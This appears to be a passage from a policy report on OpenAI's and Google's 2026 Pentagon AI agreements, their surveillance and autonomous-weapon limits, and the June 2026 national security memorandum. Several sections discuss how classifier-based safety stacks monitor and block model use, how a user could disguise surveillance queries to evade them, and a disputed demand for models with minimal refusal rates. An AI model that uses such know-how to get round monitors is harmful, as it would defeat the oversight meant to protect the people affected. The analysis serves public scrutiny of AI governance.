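OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Existing law did not stop those agencies from using a commercial model, so this would add a restriction. But the contract language OpenAI quoted did not include the promise. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that a real exclusion would appear in the contract rather than in a tweet. Mulligan declined to publish more of the text.

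The promise may also be easy to undo. OpenAI's post refers to "a new agreement" for these agencies, while Altman described "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which the two sides could negotiate privately. OpenAI's leaders did commit to announcing any change publicly, according to Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in his own name in *mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* (2026). Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, and Barak was glad to start with less sensitive work.

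Excluding the NSA and the DIA would still leave some intelligence work open to OpenAI's models. Before the amendment, Mulligan had reportedly told a colleague that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that generally governs covert action and intelligence gathering. Title 10 generally governs military operations. *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) says that work under the two titles increasingly overlaps and that both kinds can involve analyzing large datasets. The intelligence staff of a military command might therefore still be able to do analysis similar to that of the excluded agencies.

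### How well the commercial-data limit can be traced to OpenAI

There is strong evidence that OpenAI influenced the limit on commercially bought data. Altman had direct access to Michael and asked for changes before the text changed. The new text specifically mentions commercially acquired data, which the February excerpt did not. Sources familiar with the pact told Axios about Altman's request, and a Pentagon official confirmed that the department had negotiated with OpenAI.

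Altman's original proposal is not public, however, and OpenAI says the two sides worked on the wording together. OpenAI may also have been passing on other people's demands. Anthropic had already raised the same gap in the law, and Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed in support of Anthropic's position.

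Anthropic's earlier limits came from its own usage policy, which the Pentagon's platform suppliers had accepted. An under secretary negotiated the wording of OpenAI's limits himself, but that wording binds the Pentagon only in its dealings with OpenAI.

Accounts differ on why the Pentagon agreed to this within days of punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon official blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". Mulligan said the Pentagon objected to companies governing its operations through usage policies, not to safeguards in the models. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's deal because it defines most limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets.

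Tillipman's explanation fits the February text well, but it fits the commercial-data clause less well because that clause appears to rule out something the Pentagon considers lawful. Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, reports that in its last talks with Anthropic the Pentagon had insisted on being able to analyze bulk data about Americans. If he is right, either the Pentagon made a real concession to OpenAI a few days later, or it reads the clause as narrowly as Carson feared.

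### The technical limits

OpenAI says it relies on more than contract wording. The deployment is cloud-only, so the models run on remote servers and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. Barak explains that the main selling point of autonomous drones is that they keep working when an enemy jams their signals, which a drone that depends on a model in a distant data center can't do.

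Critics respond that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. Glover cites an unnamed source in The Verge who says that much of the work leading up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, also happens in the cloud. The cloud-only rule therefore makes some weapons impractical but still allows a model to help choose targets. Barak accepts that OpenAI's models may eventually help people choose targets, but thinks this would first require very extensive testing. The rule does not protect against mass surveillance, because anyone analyzing that much data would probably use the cloud anyway.

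OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the software it runs around its models. This includes classifiers, smaller models that check what the main model is doing and can block it. OpenAI says it can update these itself and will not supply models without safety training. Unlike a lawsuit, such a system could stop a forbidden use before it happens.

Surveillance may be hard for a classifier to recognize, though. Suppose an analyst uploads two million location records and asks which phones were near a certain corner at noon. The request would look the same whether the analyst was investigating a bombing or listing the people at a protest. When readers raised this problem in the comments on Barak's post, he replied that the safeguards need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it requires evading them many times without detection. But he also wrote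 that it was "too soon to know" whether the contract's protections would be enough.

The published text also doesn't answer Tillipman's question of whether the contract or the safety system prevails when the system blocks a lawful request. Mulligan recalled the Pentagon's position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want". Tillipman reads Hegseth's January memo as suggesting the opposite. Altman told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds more like hoped-for bargaining power than a contractual right.

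The last protection is OpenAI's promise that engineers with security clearances would help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These staff might notice misuse and improve the classifiers. But Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", so it seems unlikely that they could veto a mission. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would involve them meaningfully in sensitive work.

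OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, though only after the forbidden use had happened. How quickly it could leave depends on exit terms that are not public.

### What the released contract shows

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained include a February 27 version that covers the classified deployment. The Intercept found a new clause under which OpenAI places engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field.

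The engineers' stated job is to help the military use the product, not to enforce the red lines. But engineers who work beside planners every day could still affect how the military uses AI by advising them on which tasks suit the model and which outputs to check, and no policy document would record that advice.

The February 27 version also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section. However, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network documents, so the released papers may come from earlier agreements than OpenAI's. The difference therefore does not establish that OpenAI won a safeguard its competitors lacked.

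The heading also does not show who oversees the system. If the section guarantees OpenAI's control over its safety stack, it is the evidence critics have asked for and a significant concession to a supplier. If it describes how Pentagon officials monitor their own staff, OpenAI may have had no influence on it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, including a ban on using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The clause OpenAI published is narrower, because it applies only where existing rules require human control. Unless the redacted pages contain a stronger clause, Evans overstated the protection.

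It is also unclear when, or in what form, the two sides signed the March amendment. On May 1, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed OpenAI among eight suppliers. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether the company's terms on that date were the same as those of February 28, and she requested the full text. No reply appears to be public.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

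The Intercept's records also include an amendment labeled P00003, which would have expanded OpenAI's prototype agreement before the February 27 deal. The Pentagon and OpenAI deny that this was the final version. The Intercept gives this account of the dispute:

1. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003.
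2. The Pentagon later released a P00003 that lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing on the document marks it as a draft.
3. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.
4. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
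5. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped responding.
6. Days after the retraction, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.

Evans said that OpenAI had never agreed to the phrase. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI had signed an earlier version containing the phrase and a later one had replaced it, Bliss's statement would still be accurate but Evans's would not.

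If Evans is right, OpenAI got the Pentagon to drop a demand. The company would have kept more freedom to decide what its models refuse, though that freedom would not itself limit how the Pentagon uses them. The evidence is incomplete because the final text is not public, and only OpenAI says its objection led to the removal.

If the released document was the signed version after all, the Pentagon influenced a developer by persuading it to supply a more compliant model, and OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards would be much harder to believe. The document signed on February 6 and the lawyer's first answer support this interpretation. The lawyer's correction and the two denials count against it. A mix-up between drafts is plausible in such a large release, but the Pentagon could settle this by releasing the right page.

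In both versions, the Pentagon at some point wanted a model that rarely refused. That is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement in March that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", though she may have meant only the talks in late February. The comparable section of the February 27 contract has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all its text.

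People also disagree about what the phrase means. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted a model that would summarize a report on bomb damage without objecting to the word "bomb". The document sets no maximum refusal rate and does not describe the requests it covers, so it could support either reading.

### The promised working group

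OpenAI said in its March 2 update that the Pentagon planned to convene the working group of developers, cloud companies and officials mentioned earlier. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the group had met, and no membership list, agenda or recommendation appears to have been made public. The Pentagon may have held unannounced meetings, but the group can't be credited with any safeguard or use limit.

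The White House has set up other channels with AI companies, though neither of the two described here appears to be the Pentagon forum that OpenAI described. In July 2026 it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that by August it was also working with companies on undisclosed safety measures.

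## The May 2026 agreements and the June 2026 presidential memorandum

As far as the public record shows, no use limit that a developer obtained from the Pentagon had become a rule for all suppliers by early December 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks, and it could have written OpenAI's limits into all of them. On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, which could have made similar limits government policy.

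### Eight suppliers for classified networks

The Pentagon's first announcement on May 1 listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Oracle joined the list later that day, Breaking Defense reported. SpaceX was included because it had taken over xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Anthropic, still under its supply chain designation, was not on the list.

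The Department of War's updated release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, gives the purpose of all eight agreements as "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) used nearly the same phrase in its announcement. The Pentagon's release mentions no limits on surveillance or weapons. In it, the department praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which is easy to read as a comment on Anthropic.

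The release doesn't show whether the other companies' agreements contain limits. It describes all the agreements in the same words, including OpenAI's, which does contain limits.

When OpenAI announced its February deal, it wrote that it had asked the Pentagon to make the same terms available to all AI companies, a rare case of a developer publicly asking for something close to a general rule. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon offered OpenAI's wording to anyone else. Google's agreement is the only other one on the list whose limits have been reported in any detail, and its wording differs from OpenAI's.

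### Google's terms

Google confirmed its classified agreement on April 28, a day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such work. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the agreement extends an existing contract and lets the Pentagon's software send requests directly to Google's Gemini models. It permits use for "any lawful government purpose".

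Google's contract with the Pentagon is classified. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* credits its account of the terms to The Information, which relied on an anonymous source inside Google. The table compares those reported terms with the ones OpenAI published.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The system "shall not" be intentionally used for domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking with purchased data | The system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
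| Autonomous weapons | The system "will not" independently direct them where existing rules require human control | The system "should not" be used for them, or for target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety settings | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | The Pentagon can request changes |

Google's weapons clause is broader than OpenAI's because it mentions target selection, but Google's terms otherwise look weaker. The Next Web reads "should not" as advice rather than a prohibition, and the terms don't define "appropriate" oversight, so an officer's ten-second review of a list of 50 targets might qualify. Read literally, the clause would also permit mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate oversight.

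Engadget's source says Google has no veto over how the government uses its models. Google would also have trouble noticing misuse, because it can't see prompts or answers on a classified network cut off from the internet. It is unclear from the reports whether Google can refuse a request to change the safety settings.

Google and OpenAI say they share the same red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson called them a "private and public sector consensus". The Pentagon does not appear to have put these limits into a policy memo covering every supplier, which it could easily have done if it shared that consensus. It is also not known who proposed Google's wording, so the clause can't be traced to a request from the company.

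In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million prize competition to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing records that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review. A developer can always set this kind of limit without the Pentagon's agreement, but its refusal doesn't restrict what the Pentagon buys from the remaining competitors.

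Having eight suppliers also weakens each one's position in negotiations. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. That is an ordinary concern when buying software, but with seven alternatives to any one supplier, the Pentagon also has much less reason to accept a use limit it doesn't want.

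### Rules for three million users on GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff use generative AI on unclassified systems, increasingly through GenAI.mil, a portal built for the department's workforce of about three million. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million people had used it by May 1, 2026, and 1.7 million by the end of August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

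The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal on August 31. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that officials had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. The new ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom assistants. The Pentagon expects staff to use it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

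The published rules for the two new tools mostly concern data:

- Both tools are approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security level for sensitive unclassified information.
- Staff may enter controlled unclassified information, but nothing classified.
- ChatGPT Mil keeps the data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on it.

These are safeguards rather than use limits. They also make it possible to enter controlled information, which the 2023 interim guidance ruled out with public chatbots. The promise not to train on customers' data is common in business versions of AI products, so it is not evidence that OpenAI shaped a Pentagon rule.

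It is unclear whether the limits OpenAI negotiated for classified networks also cover ChatGPT Mil. Much of the commercial data available about Americans is not classified, so an office that bought a file of phone locations might be able to analyze it on GenAI.mil without using the networks that OpenAI's February agreement covers.

### What the June memorandum ordered

President Trump's memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), applies much more widely than any contract. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, whichever company's model they use. It sets four broad policies (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and orders officials to write more detailed rules under them. It states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

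Most developers would welcome the memorandum's provisions on adoption. Agencies had 120 days to update their buying procedures so that staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several companies. White House officials had 90 days to plan how to give national security agencies enough computing power, including an AI test range.

In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each asked for faster purchasing and more government computing. But Hegseth ordered much the same for the Pentagon in January 2026, so Trump's staff could have taken the ideas from his order rather than from a developer's letter.

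Another order directs agencies to help willing companies protect their models, for instance against "malicious distillation", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet the companies' employees and run joint red-teaming exercises. Developers benefit from this, but no public record shows whether they proposed it.

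### The ban on unlawful surveillance

The accountability policy bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Existing law already prohibited the unlawful kind. The word "unauthorized" could add a little, since it would cover an analyst who looked up an ex-partner's movements without permission, but agency rules generally forbid that too. The ban does not cover lawful surveillance that a superior has approved.

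A hypothetical case helps compare this with the companies' clauses. An analyst at a military command has bought phone location records for an American town and wants to use a model to track one resident's movements for a month, and the command's lawyers have approved.

| Rule | Could the analyst go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Law before the memorandum | Probably, given that agencies often buy such data without a warrant |
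| Trump's ban | Probably, because the lawyers consider the search lawful and the command has authorized it |
| OpenAI's March clause | No, on its ordinary meaning, if the model is OpenAI's |
| Google's reported clause | Probably, because following one person is not mass surveillance |

The memorandum therefore omits the part of OpenAI's clause that went beyond existing law, which covered commercially bought data. Trump signed the memorandum three months after OpenAI published the clause, so the drafters could easily have copied that part, but either nobody proposed it to them or they decided against it.

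Trump's ban is broader than OpenAI's clause in some other ways. It covers every supplier's models, and it covers agencies such as the NSA, which OpenAI says its own agreement excludes. It also does not require proof that anyone intended to spy on Americans, so it would apply if an AI agent's careless search broke the law without the analyst intending it.

Critics disagree about whether the memorandum tightened or loosened the rules. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the surveillance ban among several new restraints. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the promises to respect constitutional rights amount to "lip service". The two views are compatible because Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's earlier AI policy, which had no surveillance ban, while EPIC's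 complaint about removed guardrails makes most sense as a comparison with the Biden-era rules that Trump repealed.

### Can a supplier still switch off or change its model?

Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that military personnel depend on, at least without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses "or other means". The wording leaves some doubt about whether government approval could allow a company to shut off a system or only to modify it.

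The June memorandum is the best example of a dispute with one company leading to a rule for all of them. Under Secretary Emil Michael had argued in March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Klare links the memorandum to that dispute and concludes that officials wanted to prevent similar conflicts. He is judging from outside, and no drafter has confirmed his account. If he is right, Anthropic's conduct affected the memorandum, though the company had not asked for this rule.

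The rule may constrain OpenAI more than Anthropic. OpenAI says it controls the classifiers around its models, and a classifier that stops a request is fairly literally preventing use of the system. Anthropic says it can't change or switch off an installed copy of Claude.

Suppose OpenAI updates a classifier to catch attempts at mass surveillance, and the new version also blocks an intelligence officer who is tracing the members of a foreign bomb-making network. The Pentagon could say that OpenAI had materially modified the system without approval, while OpenAI could say that it had used the discretion its agreement gave it. To comply with the memorandum, the Pentagon might have to approve each update in advance or control the classifiers itself. Either change would weaken a safeguard that OpenAI advertised as independent.

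It is not clear that the Pentagon has applied the rule this way. No public amendment to OpenAI's agreement addresses it. Agencies could decide that a classifier update is too small to count as "material", or they could treat the classifiers as part of the system the government agreed to buy.

The rule's wording fits a use limit less closely when the limit exists only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its old terms, so those terms did not "prevent" anything in the sense that a remote switch would. An agency could still refuse to sign a contract with such a clause.

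### Ending contracts with uncooperative companies

Trump directed the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his four policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for example to keep testing a model or sharing information about threats, but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

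Law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the targets as companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". Klare also reads the order as requiring an end to AI programs with unauthorized corporate provisions. Both are probably right about the purpose, but they go beyond the wording. None of the four policies explicitly requires suppliers to accept every lawful use, and asking for one limit during negotiations is hardly a repeated pattern of conduct.

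That offers developers little reassurance, though, because the policies are vague enough to cover many disagreements and the officials who interpret them want fewer limits. The government can already end ordinary federal contracts for its own convenience, without proving fault. The memorandum requires it to do so in some cases, and adds to the risk that Anthropic's designation had already created for any company seeking use limits.

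### What the repeal of the 2024 memorandum removed

The June memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that the 2024 document applied mainly to the government rather than private companies. Its most specific limits on AI use were in a companion framework for the military and intelligence agencies.

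Under that framework, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove human involvement from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI for other high-impact purposes only with safeguards such as risk assessments, testing and human oversight, though they could waive some of these.

Trump's memorandum, unlike the 2024 framework, does not list specific things that officials must not do. It requires AI systems to be tested, reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. These duties are general, so a commander could comply with the memorandum and still not know which lawful uses were forbidden.

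Some of the old limits may return in the governance policy that Trump ordered. He wanted it to match the White House's rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate," and those rules require extra safeguards for high-impact AI. But these safeguards are not a substitute for a ban, and the qualifier gives the policy's drafters wide discretion to omit requirements.

The repeal is also evidence that developers did not control the policy, since Anthropic had asked the White House to build on the Biden framework. The new memorandum orders standard test methods, which Anthropic also wanted, but assigns the work to defense and intelligence officials rather than NIST.

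Congress has considered putting similar limits into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI. These limits would cover every supplier, and a later defense secretary could not remove them by memo. The bill had not reached the Senate floor in June, and no such limits appear to have become law since.

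### Which required documents have appeared

Officials had 90 days, until September 3, to finish some of the new rules and 120 days, until October 3, to finish others. These are the ones most likely to affect how the Pentagon uses generative AI:

| Document | Who writes it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary | September 3 |
| Policy for AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3 |
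| Classified annex | Not specified | September 3 |
| Standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | The Pentagon, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence | October 3 |
| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The Pentagon, the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence | October 3 |

None of these appears to be public as of early December 2026. Outsiders would not expect to see the annex. Drafts of the last two documents were due at the White House by October 3 for review before any publication, so the NSA and the Pentagon could have met the deadline without the public knowing.

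MeriTalk reported that Trump reconstituted the committee in another memorandum on June 12, a week after making it responsible for the governance policy, and gave the NSA's director a stronger role in securing national security systems. The change may have slowed work on the policy, although nobody appears to have offered it as an explanation.

The Pentagon must update all its relevant AI policies to match the new guidance, but it cannot do so until the missing documents are issued. It must then review those policies every year. The updates could affect the CDAO's 2024 toolkit and guardrails memo as well as newer rules. The annual reviews would give suppliers a regular opportunity to ask for changes.

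It is unclear whether developers have had any say so far. The June 5 memorandum gives them no formal part in revising the directive, writing the governance policy or choosing the test methods. Trump's executive order of three days earlier, by contrast, had officials design the voluntary testing framework "with AI developers". The memorandum does call for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", mainly to speed up adoption, and officials can consult companies without being told to.

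Trump also ordered work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts from outside government who could help when needed. Crowell & Moring notes that he did not explain how it would work, and asks whether companies might feel that taking part is a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. If developers' employees joined and advised on test methods, the reserve would give their companies another form of access.

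### The revision of Directive 3000.09

A use limit would matter most in the directive on autonomous weapons, but Trump gave Hegseth only a short instruction for revising it. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and must be consistent with the four policies. The instruction does not mention the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so Hegseth could keep, strengthen or weaken it.

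Senators questioned the revision almost immediately. In a June letter, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' discretion. About a week later, Gallego told NOTUS that he had received no reply. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive maintains this.

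The official's description is stricter than the directive, which does not require a person to approve each strike. If Hegseth wrote that promise into the new version, it would be a much stronger limit than any a developer has obtained by contract. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was not very worried about the revision because he expects the military to want weapons that work reliably. He would still like Congress to guarantee a human role in decisions to use force.

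No new text of the directive is public, so how it will treat generative AI is unknown. The current version has no testing protocol for generative AI, as NOTUS notes, and does not cover language models outside weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that approach, the senior officials who review autonomous weapons might also have to approve a language model before it could choose targets for a missile battery.

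Such a change could strengthen OpenAI's contract without renegotiation. The contract's weapons clause applies wherever "Department policy requires human control", so a stricter directive would make the clause apply in more cases. A looser directive would make it apply in fewer, unless OpenAI won its disputed argument that the February 2026 rules still govern its agreement.

Tan found the update still pending in late July. In the week of the September deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as a future decision, and argued that building human control into the weapons mattered more than defining them. A Senate panel has approved its own proposal, which would require ways for people to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and records of how the system selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel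 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Meanwhile, on September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together under a four-star commander. A November 30 memo set a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating and ordered implementation guidance for the armed forces by December 4 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent's account of the memo does not mention a revised directive. Unless Hegseth has signed a new version without publishing it, the 2023 directive still applies to the weapons this command will use.
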